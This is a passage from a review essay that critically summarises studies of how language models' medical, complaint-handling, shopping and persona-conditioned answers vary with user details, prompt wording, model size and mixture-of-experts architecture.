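Small details in the cases can also hide a bias or create the appearance of one. In a pilot, the case notes included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it in every response. Those two models gave patients nearly identical ratings because they were not assessing pain, so the researchers removed the number before the main tests. In the tests with names, Gemma appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men. Almost all of this difference came from one White man's name, Greg Baker. Compared with the second White man, Todd Walsh, the average difference was 0.01 points.

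Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had a flip rate of zero for pain ratings on the six prepared cases. It gave each case the same rating regardless of the patient or the seed. Its ratings ranged from 6 to 8 across cases, so the symptoms had some effect. On Q-Pain, however, it chose the high opioid dose in at least 93% of responses, and only 5% of its responses fully matched the clinical expert's answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning off matched the expert most often, at 85%, but it was one of the few configurations with a detectable difference by race.

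The expert chose a low dose in all 50 cases, so a model that habitually chooses low doses will score well, even though some patients may need more. DeepSeek's higher agreement with the expert therefore does not show that it makes better medical decisions. Still, ranking the two models by agreement with the expert would have reversed their order by invariance.

The choice of model affected the recommended treatment far more than the patient's race or sex did. When the patient was a White man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. The same Gemma model recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when an online provider ran it at higher numerical precision than when the researchers ran a compressed copy locally. The provider's software and prompt format also differed, so precision may not be the cause. Still, audit results for one copy of a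 model may not hold for another.

The contrast with the *Nature Medicine* study may be partly due to its labels, which included homelessness, income and sexuality as well as race. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. Young and Matthews also asked for short answers in a fixed format, and models that treat patients alike in that format might not do so in longer notes.

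### Steady answers that are wrong

A medical model can be consistent without being accurate. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five models that can run on an ordinary computer in a clinic. The models answered 200 questions from each of three medical tests: MedQA (based on US licensing exams), MedMCQA (based on Indian entrance exams) and PubMedQA. Each question came in five wordings, including a formal one, a plain one and one that told the model to answer as a physician.

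The consistency score is the share of the five wordings that produced the model's most common answer to a question. Accuracy is the share of questions on which that most common answer was correct. The table averages both figures over the three tests for the four instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Parameters | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.86 | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.79 | 57% |
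| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8B | 0.75 | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 7B | 0.81 | 44% |

Consistency did not increase with model size. Gemma 2, the smallest of the four models, was the most consistent and the least accurate. On MedQA, it gave the same answer to all five wordings of 127 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. A clinician who rephrased a question and trusted Gemma 2's answer because it stayed the same would therefore have been misled more often than not. On PubMedQA, Gemma 2's accuracy was 33%, no better than picking at random among yes, no and maybe.

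The fifth model, Meditron-7B, scored even lower than Gemma despite extra training on medical texts. It had no instruction tuning, and its score was low largely because it often failed to answer in the required form. On PubMedQA, this happened in 99% of its responses.

These are old and very small models, and four are too few to establish a trend in either direction. The wordings also varied the style of the question and did not identify the user. Hariprasad concludes that asking a model to play a physician always lowered accuracy, but Llama 3.2 did best on PubMedQA with that wording.

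Larger models can have a similar problem. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how often ten leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with their own earlier work. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. The researchers compared these self-consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

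The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on MedQA. They estimated that a 0.2 increase in self-consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Scoring ten points higher on MedQA was associated with about 16% lower odds.

The finding is not a good reason for a buyer to prefer inconsistent models. It rests on differences between only ten models, and within a single model, self-consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The association also became much weaker when the researchers dropped one of their 12 tests, which checks whether a model will produce an incomplete explanation and then approve it. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could score well on that test and also fail to catch mistakes.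 Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they did not fully separate self-consistency from a tendency to say yes.

Self-consistency also differs from invariance across users, so a model could be self-consistent and still give a teacher and a physician different advice. The result shows that a model with high exam scores can be stable in one way and unreliable in another.

### The role a user states

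Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether the length of a model's medical answers and the safety warnings in them change when users mention that they are patients or professionals. They gave five open models 50 harmless medical questions and counted the words in each answer. They also asked another 50 questions, these about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, and checked whether the answers contained a warning. They asked each question without a role and with each of three roles.

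| User's stated role | Average length | Safety answers with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 188 words | 90.8% |
| Patient | 259 words | 99.2% |
| Physician | 268 words | 94.4% |
| Pharmacology researcher | 268 words | 89.6% |

All five models gave their shortest answers to users who stated no role, and physicians and patients received answers of similar length. Neither professional role led to significantly fewer warnings, although Sadi and colleagues had expected professionals to receive fewer.

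The higher rate for patients is hard to interpret. These users said they were patients "just prescribed this", even when the question was about ladders or grease fires. A mention of medication may justify a warning, whoever is asking. The experiment also had no neutral opening sentence for comparison, so adding any words to the question may account for some of the extra length.

The researchers did not score quality, so the longer answers may not have been better. A missing warning is more serious than a difference in length. As in the pain audit, the choice of model mattered more than who the user was. For users without a role, average length ranged from 70 words in one model to 326 in another.

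### Different cues, different conclusions

Weeber and colleagues' comparison of six cues included both advice and factual tasks. When models advised users on whether to see a doctor, answers differed significantly between groups in 10 of 18 combinations of cue and demographic variable, compared with 6 of 18 when the models judged whether medical claims were true. A test of medical knowledge may therefore understate how much medical advice varies, but the comparison is only suggestive because it uses one set of questions of each kind.

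Some differences were large. When the prompt stated the user's age, models told older users to see a doctor over ten percentage points more often and recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for them. The researchers suggest that models assume older people have more health problems and more work experience. Such assumptions are sometimes reasonable, but these medical questions were meant to have the same right answers for every group.

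The cue also affected which groups appeared to be at a disadvantage. One task used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. When the cue was a conversation history, models tended to agree with the forum's verdict more often for Black users than for White users, but the pattern reversed when the prompt stated the user's race. Adding any cue could lower agreement with the forum by up to seven points.

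Real conversation histories are the most natural of the six cues, and the others were poor substitutes for them. Histories produced significant differences in nine combinations, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those. In 15 combinations, histories produced no significant differences, but at least one other cue did in 12 of them. A test with stated identities could therefore find differences that users would not encounter, or miss ones that they would.

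Results were also more similar within a model family than across families. For these tasks, a buyer who tested one model would learn more about others in its family than about another developer's model of the same size.

### Who complains and how they write

Companies use language models to sort complaints and decide on remedies. A complaint seldom states the writer's education or income, but its style can suggest both. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) separated the effect of these stylistic cues from the effect of rewording in general.

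The audit used complaints from a public database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Two language models each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles combined age, education, socioeconomic status, and urban or rural background. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a model called Jev then chose among no action, action without payment, and payment. Jev gives a probability for each remedy, which allows a finer analysis than a single choice. The main tests used 1,000 complaints that Priest had held back from the exploratory work.

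Remedies were slightly more generous when the writing style suggested an older, college-educated or better-off writer. Payment rates never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. A gap that small can still matter when payments are rare. If a system pays in 5% of cases, half a point is a tenth of that rate.

Individual decisions were less stable than the group averages. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about payment in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases. For comparison, a system that paid out on 5% of texts at random would give different decisions in 9.5% of pairs.

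The writer's apparent background accounted for little of this. For Jev, persona effects that appeared in both models' rewrites made up an estimated 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from which model did the rewriting, its particular wording, the order in which Jev saw the options, and random noise. The figure could understate the persona's role, because each rewriting model produced only one version per style. If a persona changed a complaint's outcome in only one model's rewrite, the analysis could not distinguish this from an effect of wording. The estimate applies only to Jev, not to the two GPT models.

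Rewrites can change facts by accident. Two other language models checked a sample of the rewrites for changes that could affect the remedy. One flagged 3.3% of them and the other flagged 11.7%. Decisions were still unstable among the rewrites that neither model flagged.

Priest also changed relevant facts, for instance by adding a documented error by the bank or making the problem the writer's own fault. All three systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to these changes than to changes in style, so their stability did not come simply from ignoring the complaints. This kind of check distinguishes a system that disregards irrelevant context from one that disregards everything, and most of the tests described so far lack it.

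Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its socioeconomic gap by 87%. The model remained about as sensitive to facts as before. With Jev, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps and did not make individual decisions more stable. A company would therefore have to test this remedy on its own system and find a separate one for decisions that change with the wording.

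If a tester compared one complaint in an educated writer's style with one in a less educated writer's style, a difference in outcome would more likely come from the wording than from the writer's apparent background. To detect a small bias between groups, the tester has to average over many complaints and several rewordings. An arbitrary refusal still harms the individual complainant as much as a biased one does.

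### Brand recommendations

Changing the description of the user had a clearer effect on shopping advice. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked models with web search for recommendations such as the best software for managing customers. Each question began with one of ten descriptions of the buyer, for example the founder of a one-person company, an executive at a large firm or a small-business owner in London. The models answered every combination of question and buyer ten times.

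The researchers measured the overlap between two lists of recommended brands by dividing the number of brands on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of five brands with three in common have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. In the table, low and high refer to how much reasoning the model was set to do.

| Model | Overlap, same buyer | Overlap, different buyers | Difference (95% interval) |
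|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, low | 0.47 | 0.35 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.09) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 0.51 | 0.34 | −0.16 (−0.19 to −0.14) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.42 | 0.22 | −0.20 (−0.26 to −0.16) |

When the same buyer asked again, the lists overlapped by only about half, and changing the buyer reduced the overlap further in all three cases. Market leaders mostly kept their place whoever was asking, but up to 75% of recommendations among mid-sized brands changed with the buyer. That figure includes changes that occur even when the same buyer asks again, so the buyer's identity accounts for only part of it.

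Jack and colleagues expected the stronger model to change less, because earlier work found that stronger models vary less when they choose words at random. Sonnet, which they consider the stronger model, changed the most, but the evidence for this ranking is thin. Sonnet answered only four of the eight questions, and its interval overlaps with that of GPT-5.4-mini at high effort. It is separate only from the interval at the low setting, by a very small margin. The developers have not published the sizes of these models, so the result is not direct evidence about parameter count. All four authors work at one company, Unusual, and some of their baselines come from Jack's earlier audits.

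They offer three explanations. One is that random variation is separate from responsiveness to the user, so a model can vary little at random and still respond strongly to who is asking. This is logically sound and removes the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't explain why Sonnet would respond more. Sonnet also had the lowest overlap when the same buyer asked again, so in this test it wasn't the steadier model even in terms of random variation.

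Another possible explanation is that many of the changes were appropriate, since the descriptions included the buyer's company size, industry and country. The founder of a one-person company and an executive at a large firm need different software, so recommending the same product to both would ignore relevant information. However, the audit has no independent judgement of which brands suit which buyer, so it cannot distinguish a sensible change, such as dropping a product that a London business cannot buy, from a stereotype about what small firms can afford.

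The explanation the authors find most promising is that the description of the buyer may have more influence on a model's choice when the model relies more on what it learned in training. In one of Jack's earlier audits, 43% to 52% of the brands that Anthropic's models recommended had no visible support in the search results, compared with 8% to 29% for OpenAI's. The authors call the explanation speculative because they did not measure support in the search results and the influence of the buyer's description in the same runs. Running one model with and without web search would test it directly.

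These last two explanations can both be true, since a model might use its training to work out what a buyer needs. Testers could check whether the changes are useful by asking people who know the market to list suitable brands for each buyer before the test. They could also add details that should make no difference, such as the buyer's favourite sport. A model that uses context well would change its list when the company's size changes, but not when the buyer's favourite sport does.

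## Experiments that give the model itself a persona

Operators often tell a model to play a role, such as a tax adviser, before any user writes to it. Experiments on these assigned personas are relevant to user context because they also place a description of a person before an unchanged question, and because they cover many model sizes and families.

These experiments provide indirect evidence because an assigned persona is an instruction to the model, so some change in the answer is intended. A model that makes more mistakes after being told it is uneducated may be doing as asked. A change counts against the model only if an irrelevant persona detail caused it, or if it alters something the persona should not affect, such as compliance with a required word count.

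### Names and favourite colours

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with personas that had nothing to do with the task. Each persona gave the model one of twelve first names or one of six favourite colours. The models were three sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and they answered 21,575 questions in 27 tasks covering mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. For each task, the researchers took the lowest accuracy under any name, or any colour, and subtracted the accuracy without a persona.

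These details had a significant effect, usually a harmful one, on 14% to 59% of tasks. The share was lowest for Qwen2.5 3B with colours and highest for Llama 3.1 70B with colours and Llama 3.1 8B with names, which tied. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

Chance could account for the low end of this range, because the worst of several scores tends to be low even if none of the personas matters. If each persona had a 2.5% chance of producing a false drop, and the comparisons were independent and not corrected for multiple testing, about 14% of tasks would show a false drop with six colours and 26% with twelve names. The true figures would be lower because every comparison shares the same baseline. A rate of 59% is well above both figures.

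Model size had no significant effect on the harm from irrelevant persona details in a regression that accounted for model family and task. With only nine models, however, the analysis could have missed a modest benefit of size. Larger models did make better use of relevant details. They gained more from an expert persona written for the individual question, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation, and their accuracy depended more on how well the persona's field matched the question. The personas written for individual questions may have contained hints, because another model wrote them after reading the question.

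Stable answers are a poor goal for some personas, such as those that state a level of education. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the persona's education in 51% to 88% of tasks. Luz de Araujo and colleagues count this as a success, since a persona's education should affect what it knows. Smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relationship.

The researchers also tried three remedies. One told the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect its work, another had it answer without the persona and then revise the answer in character, and the third combined the two. All three made irrelevant personas less harmful in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, but overall they increased the number of tasks harmed in smaller models. Two large models are weak evidence, but the remedy in the tests of answer preferences had also worked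 best on a large model.

### Repeating a role and changing it

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same role and, separately, how much they vary when the role changes. They had 15 models from six families play 100 invented people and answer the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard psychological survey. The models answered each question ten times in each role, on a scale from 0 to 5.

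- Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the ratings when the same persona answers the same question again. It is high when the noise floor is low.
- Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings for a question, averaged over all the questions. It measures how much the answers depend on the role.

The table shows the six series in which the researchers could rank models by size.

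| Series (smaller and larger model) | Robustness, smaller | Robustness, larger | Susceptibility, smaller | Susceptibility, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet) | 92.0 | 107.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash Lite, Flash) | 27.7 | 10.0 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4.1 (Nano, full) | 12.3 | 14.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o (Mini, full) | 12.9 | 9.8 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 (Scout, Maverick) | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
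| Grok 4 (Fast, full) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Robustness varied far more between models than susceptibility did. Its standard deviation across the 15 models was about 152% of its mean, compared with about 13% for susceptibility. Part of this contrast arises because robustness is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation of a model's ratings, which exaggerates differences among very steady models. That standard deviation averaged about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.3 for Grok 4. If robustness were expressed as these standard deviations instead, the spread across models would be about 75% of the mean, still far more than for susceptibility.

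Costa and colleagues report that model family explains 96.3% of the variation in robustness. They took the logarithm of each model's score and split the variance into between-family and within-family parts. Repeating the calculation on the published scores gives the same result. About four-fifths of the remaining 3.7% comes from the two Gemini models, the smaller of which was almost three times as robust as the larger.

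The division has no separate term for size, so the share it assigns to family reflects everything that differs between families, including any differences in size. Comparisons within a series are better evidence on size, and they show no consistent direction. The researchers attribute the family differences to post-training, but models from one family also share an architecture, training data and often the software that runs them.

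Model family accounts for 53.9% of the variance in susceptibility, but sorting the 15 models into six groups at random would account for about 36% on average. The differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.137), though family could still have an effect. Larger models tended to be slightly more susceptible, but this trend was not significant either (p = 0.150).

Susceptibility is the closer of the two measures to a framing effect, but a high score is not necessarily a fault. The study found almost no correlation (−0.03) between robustness and susceptibility, so how consistently a model repeats its ratings in the same role does not predict how much its ratings change between roles. For example, the two Claude models gave almost identical ratings every time they repeated a role, but their ratings changed with the role about as much as the average model's.

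### The order and wording of the questions

Changing the order of the questions changes how even very large models describe themselves. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (the PERSIST project), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues had models rate 71 statements from two personality questionnaires on a five-point scale. According to the abstract, they tested 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, but the methods section lists 29 models, including two from Anthropic whose sizes are unknown. The main experiments used 250 random question orders and a temperature of 0.

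Larger models' ratings of the same statement varied significantly less, but even models above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points. A model that rated a statement 4 in nine out of ten runs and 5 in the other would have a standard deviation of 0.3.

Some of the improvement with size may come from the rating scale. Larger models described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic, with scores closer to the ends of the scale. A rating of 5 cannot go higher, so extreme answers have less room to vary. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this could reduce variability without making the model's behaviour more stable.

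Two further comparisons gave opposite results for size. When the models could see their earlier answers in the conversation, ratings became more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger models. Rewording the statements increased variability in the four larger models but had no significant effect in the smaller ones. The p-values for the larger group are below 0.01, which this type of test cannot produce from four observations. The observations must therefore have been individual questions or ratings rather than models, so the test does not show that the results would hold for other large models.

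Models' ratings varied less when they played a Buddhist monk, and more when they played a person with schizophrenia, than when they acted as an ordinary assistant. Someone who tests a model as an ordinary assistant may therefore misjudge its stability in another role.

The wording of the prompt also matters on exam questions. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, assigned 41 personas to five models, from "a lawyer" to "a non-binary person". The models answered about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 48 settings, which combined four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. The researchers measured three kinds of instability:

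- the average difference in a persona's accuracy between two settings, in percentage points;
- how much the ranking of personas by accuracy changes between settings, weighted by how far apart their accuracies are;
- among the questions a persona answers correctly in at least one setting, the share it does not answer correctly in all 48.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Accuracy instability | Ranking instability | Question instability |
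|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8% |

The smallest model in each family was the least stable on all three measures. Of the two larger Qwen models, the 14-billion-parameter model answered more of the same questions correctly across settings, but its accuracy and its ranking of personas were slightly less stable than those of the 7-billion-parameter model.

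The question instability figures look alarming partly because a single wrong answer in 48 settings is enough to make a question count as unstable. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly in each setting would have a question instability of over 99%. Lucky guesses also count against weak models, as they do in the loss rate. Question instability is better for comparing models of similar accuracy than for estimating how often a user would see an answer change.

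Prompt wording caused more instability than temperature did. In Llama 3.2 1B, moving from a stable setting to an unstable one changed which personas had the highest and lowest accuracy, so here too an effect of wording could be mistaken for bias towards a group.

These scores come from changing the settings while keeping the persona the same. When Guerra-Solano and Li changed the persona instead, accuracy varied more in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 8-billion-parameter one. Even the larger models answered different questions correctly under different personas. The overlap was smaller among gender personas than among age personas, but the comparison is uneven because there were five gender personas and three age personas, and five sets of answers are less likely to agree than three.

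### Reasoning and instruction following

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* and found that the effect of size varied by task. They identified neurons associated with each of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion, and strengthened or suppressed them while the model worked, rather than describing a persona in the prompt. This removes the effect of adding words to the prompt, but it is less like anything a user does.

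On tests of multi-step reasoning and school mathematics, the effect of these personalities was largest at 7 billion parameters and fell sharply to near noise level at 14 billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that personality affects reasoning less in larger models. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows explicit instructions about its form, the effect was large at every size.

The loss of reasoning accuracy from adding a personality first grew with model size, then shrank at 14 billion parameters. The initial growth may be because the smallest model had little accuracy to lose, since it solved only 12% of the reasoning problems and 14% of the mathematics problems without a personality. This cannot explain the smaller loss at 14 billion parameters, because that model started with higher accuracy than the 7-billion model (78% against 67% on reasoning) and had more to lose. The claim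 that size protects reasoning therefore depends on one model. The same steering may also affect a larger model's personality less.

Giving a model a persona in words can make it worse at following instructions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which users had given the model a role, such as data scientist. They made two versions of each request, with and without the role, and added the same checkable requirements to both. Both versions of one request required exactly eight sentences and a fixed closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns.

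The table shows the share of prompts on which the model met every requirement. The last column shows the drop divided by the score without a role.

| Model | No role | With role | Drop in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | 24.5 | 32% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | 27.0 | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | 27.1 | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | 28.9 | 34% |
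| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 20.1 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 17.0 | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 29.3 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 30.1 | 34% |

All eight models lost between 17 and 30 points when given a role. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the drop grew with size, but a model nearly 100 times larger than another lost only four points more. Models that followed instructions better without a role also lost more points, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Much of that correlation arises because the scores with a role all fall between 52% and 60%, so a model that starts higher loses more. As a share of the starting score, the drop was nearly the same across the Qwen3.5 family.

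A higher starting score was still somewhat useful. Gemini and Llama lost the most points when given a role, but they had the two highest scores both with and without one. Someone who has to assign a role would do better with either of them than with Claude, which lost the fewest points but met every requirement slightly less often.

The role also brought benefits, so this drop cannot be treated purely as unwanted sensitivity. Ratings of expert depth rose by about 18 to 20 points in the Qwen models and by 8 points in GPT-5.4, but hardly changed in Claude or Llama. The largest Qwen model did most of the rating, so the Qwen gains should be read with some caution, although judges from three other developers also found a positive effect overall. Ji and colleagues found that longer replies did not explain the failures to follow instructions. Most of these failures involved requirements about the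 reply's content rather than its format.

The two studies found opposite effects on the type of instruction IFEval tests. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering towards any of the personalities raised average IFEval scores by 11 to 15 points, while the roles in Ji's test lowered scores in every model. The studies differ in how they induced the persona, whether it was a personality or a profession, and whether the model answered once or held a conversation. Any of these differences could matter, so the claim that personas affect instruction following is too broad to apply to a new system without testing it.

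### Where size helped

Larger models were usually steadier when the experimenters changed the order of the questions or the format of the prompt. This is useful, but it is closer to low noise than to stability across users. Larger models were not clearly less affected by the persona itself, except for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on reasoning.

The names and favourite colours are the most similar to irrelevant user context, because they don't change the correct answer and nobody intends them to. However, Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test whether a model that does worse when told its own favourite colour also does worse when told the user's. A buyer would need to test the model with the user's favourite colour to learn how a user's details affect its answers.

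## Comparisons of architecture, reasoning and agent set-ups

Two models of similar size can process the same prompt differently. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token, a reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, and an agent may revise its work over several rounds of feedback. Buyers usually know which type they are getting, even when the developer does not publish the model's size.

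### A measure of change inside the model

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They count six model families but list five: Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM.

Most tests of prompt sensitivity count how often the answer changes. Qin and colleagues instead split the score a model gives the correct answer (its log odds) into the effects of single words and combinations of words. They then measure how much these effects change between equivalent prompts.

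To find the effects, they mask words in the question and record the score each time. In an invented example using the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner, the score for this meaning is 0 with both words masked, 0.1 with only "green" visible, 0.2 with only "hand" visible and 1.5 with both visible. The pair's effect beyond what each word does alone is then 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.2. The effects of larger combinations are calculated the same way, and all the effects add up to the model's full score. The method takes a lot of computation for long prompts, because *n* words can be masked in 2ⁿ ways.

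If a combination has the effect *a* under one prompt and *b* under another, its relative change is |*a* − *b*| divided by the average of |*a*| and |*b*|. The relative change is 0 when the effect stays the same, 0.67 when it doubles and 2 when it changes sign. A model's sensitivity score is the average relative change over all combinations whose effect is large enough under at least one of the two prompts.

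One example in the paper asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the researchers changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt, a model changed its answer from dogs to chickens. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" together barely changed, from 0.624 to 0.608, a relative change of 0.03. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.518 to −0.059, a relative change of 2. If these were the only two combinations, the sensitivity score would be about 1.01.

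Models with higher scores tended to give less consistent answers, but a buyer cannot tell how many more answers will flip when the score is 0.1 higher. Any change of sign counts as 2, so a fall from 0.518 to −0.059 counts as much as a fall to −0.518. Most of the larger effects also changed sign or changed substantially in size when the answer stayed the same.

### Size within a series and across series

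The main tests used five layouts of each multiple-choice question that differed only in capitalization, punctuation and the format of the option labels. The questions came from MMLU and from ARC, a set of school science questions. On ARC, sensitivity scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the least sensitive model, to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

| Series | Sizes | Sensitivity scores, in order of size |
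|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 1.684, 1.676, 1.606, 1.565, 1.454, 1.430, 1.268 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 1.668, 1.639, 1.484, 1.499, 1.425, 1.406 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B, 13B, 70B | 1.691, 1.541, 1.433 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 1.739, 1.629, 1.631, 1.623 |
| OLMo base | 1B, 7B | 1.632, 1.699 |

Within a series, larger models were generally less sensitive, most clearly in Qwen2.5 and Llama 2. In OLMo 2, almost all the improvement came between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the older OLMo base models, however, the larger one was more sensitive.

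Size predicts sensitivity much less well across model series than within one. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct scored 1.477, well below OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 1.623. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 1.368 and was less sensitive than the 32-billion-parameter models of both later Qwen generations.

Instruction-tuned models were also nearly always less sensitive than their base versions. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity considerably, and a second and third reduced it further by smaller amounts. Larger size, instruction tuning, worked examples and dense architecture all reduced sensitivity mainly by stabilizing the effects of single words and small combinations of words. Effects that involved more than two-thirds of the words stayed unstable.

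### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Qin and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models in the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families were generally more sensitive than dense ones. Many of these MoE models activate fewer parameters per token, which alone could explain the result, so the researchers compared four pairs with similar numbers of active parameters.

| MoE model (active parameters) | Dense model | ARC: MoE | ARC: dense | MMLU: MoE | MMLU: dense |
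|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE Chat (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 1.665 | 1.606 | 1.640 | 1.625 |
| OLMoE base (1B) | OLMo-1B base | 1.714 | 1.632 | 1.717 | 1.658 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B base (3B) | Qwen3-4B base | 1.642 | 1.568 | 1.680 | 1.599 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct (3B) | Qwen3-4B Instruct | 1.580 | 1.483 | 1.617 | 1.551 |

The MoE model was more sensitive than the dense model in every pair and on both question sets. But only the Qwen3 pairs come from the same generation, and in those the dense model uses a third more parameters per token. If sensitivity fell linearly with the logarithm of size between the dense Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, a dense 3-billion model would score about 1.54 on ARC. The difference in active parameters would then explain about half of the gap in the last row.

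The result also depends on which dense model is used for comparison. The instruction-tuned OLMoE (1.723) scored slightly better than the dense OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters (1.739). Qwen1.5-MoE Chat did slightly better than the dense Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.676) but much worse than the dense Qwen2-1.5B (1.477). The two dense Qwen models have the same developer and number of parameters, but their scores differ by about twice the largest gap in the table.

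Mixtral 8x7B is an exception to the general pattern. Its base version scored 1.695, compared with 1.752 for the dense Mistral 7B, and the instruction-tuned versions of the two models tied at 1.631. Qin and colleagues attribute this to Mixtral's 13 billion active parameters, nearly twice as many as Mistral 7B.

How dense and MoE models compare may also depend partly on what the tester changes. Nine of ten dense models were more sensitive to added punctuation than to changed capitals, while five of six MoE models showed the reverse. These differences were all below 0.1.

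The evidence against using total parameters to predict stability is stronger. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct scored 1.580, which is far from the dense Qwen3-32B's 1.406 and falls between the scores of the dense models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. At least on this measure, it was less stable than a dense model of similar total size.

Qin and colleagues suggest that MoE models are more sensitive because a change of format can lead the router to choose different experts, but they did not record which experts the models used. One could test this directly by recording the experts used under both prompt formats, then forcing the model to use the same experts for both and checking whether its sensitivity falls.

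These tests gave the model no information about the user. Further tests, mainly on Llama 2 models, used paraphrased or reordered open-ended instructions and supported the same conclusions, but they also didn't tell the model who was asking. The method could be extended to user context quite easily because it treats everything outside the question and its options as background. A tester could add "I am a physician" to the background and measure how the effects of the question's words change.

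The experiments on user framing also do not show whether architecture affects stability. The two most stable models in the tests by Akpinar and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, are both MoE models, but they were also among the most accurate, which may explain their stability. Okite and colleagues tested Mixtral, and Seo and colleagues tested Llama 4 Maverick, but both models differ from the dense models in their families in size as well as architecture. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to compare a dense and an MoE model with the same training data, post-training and number of active parameters, testing each with and without user context.

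### How a router could respond to the user

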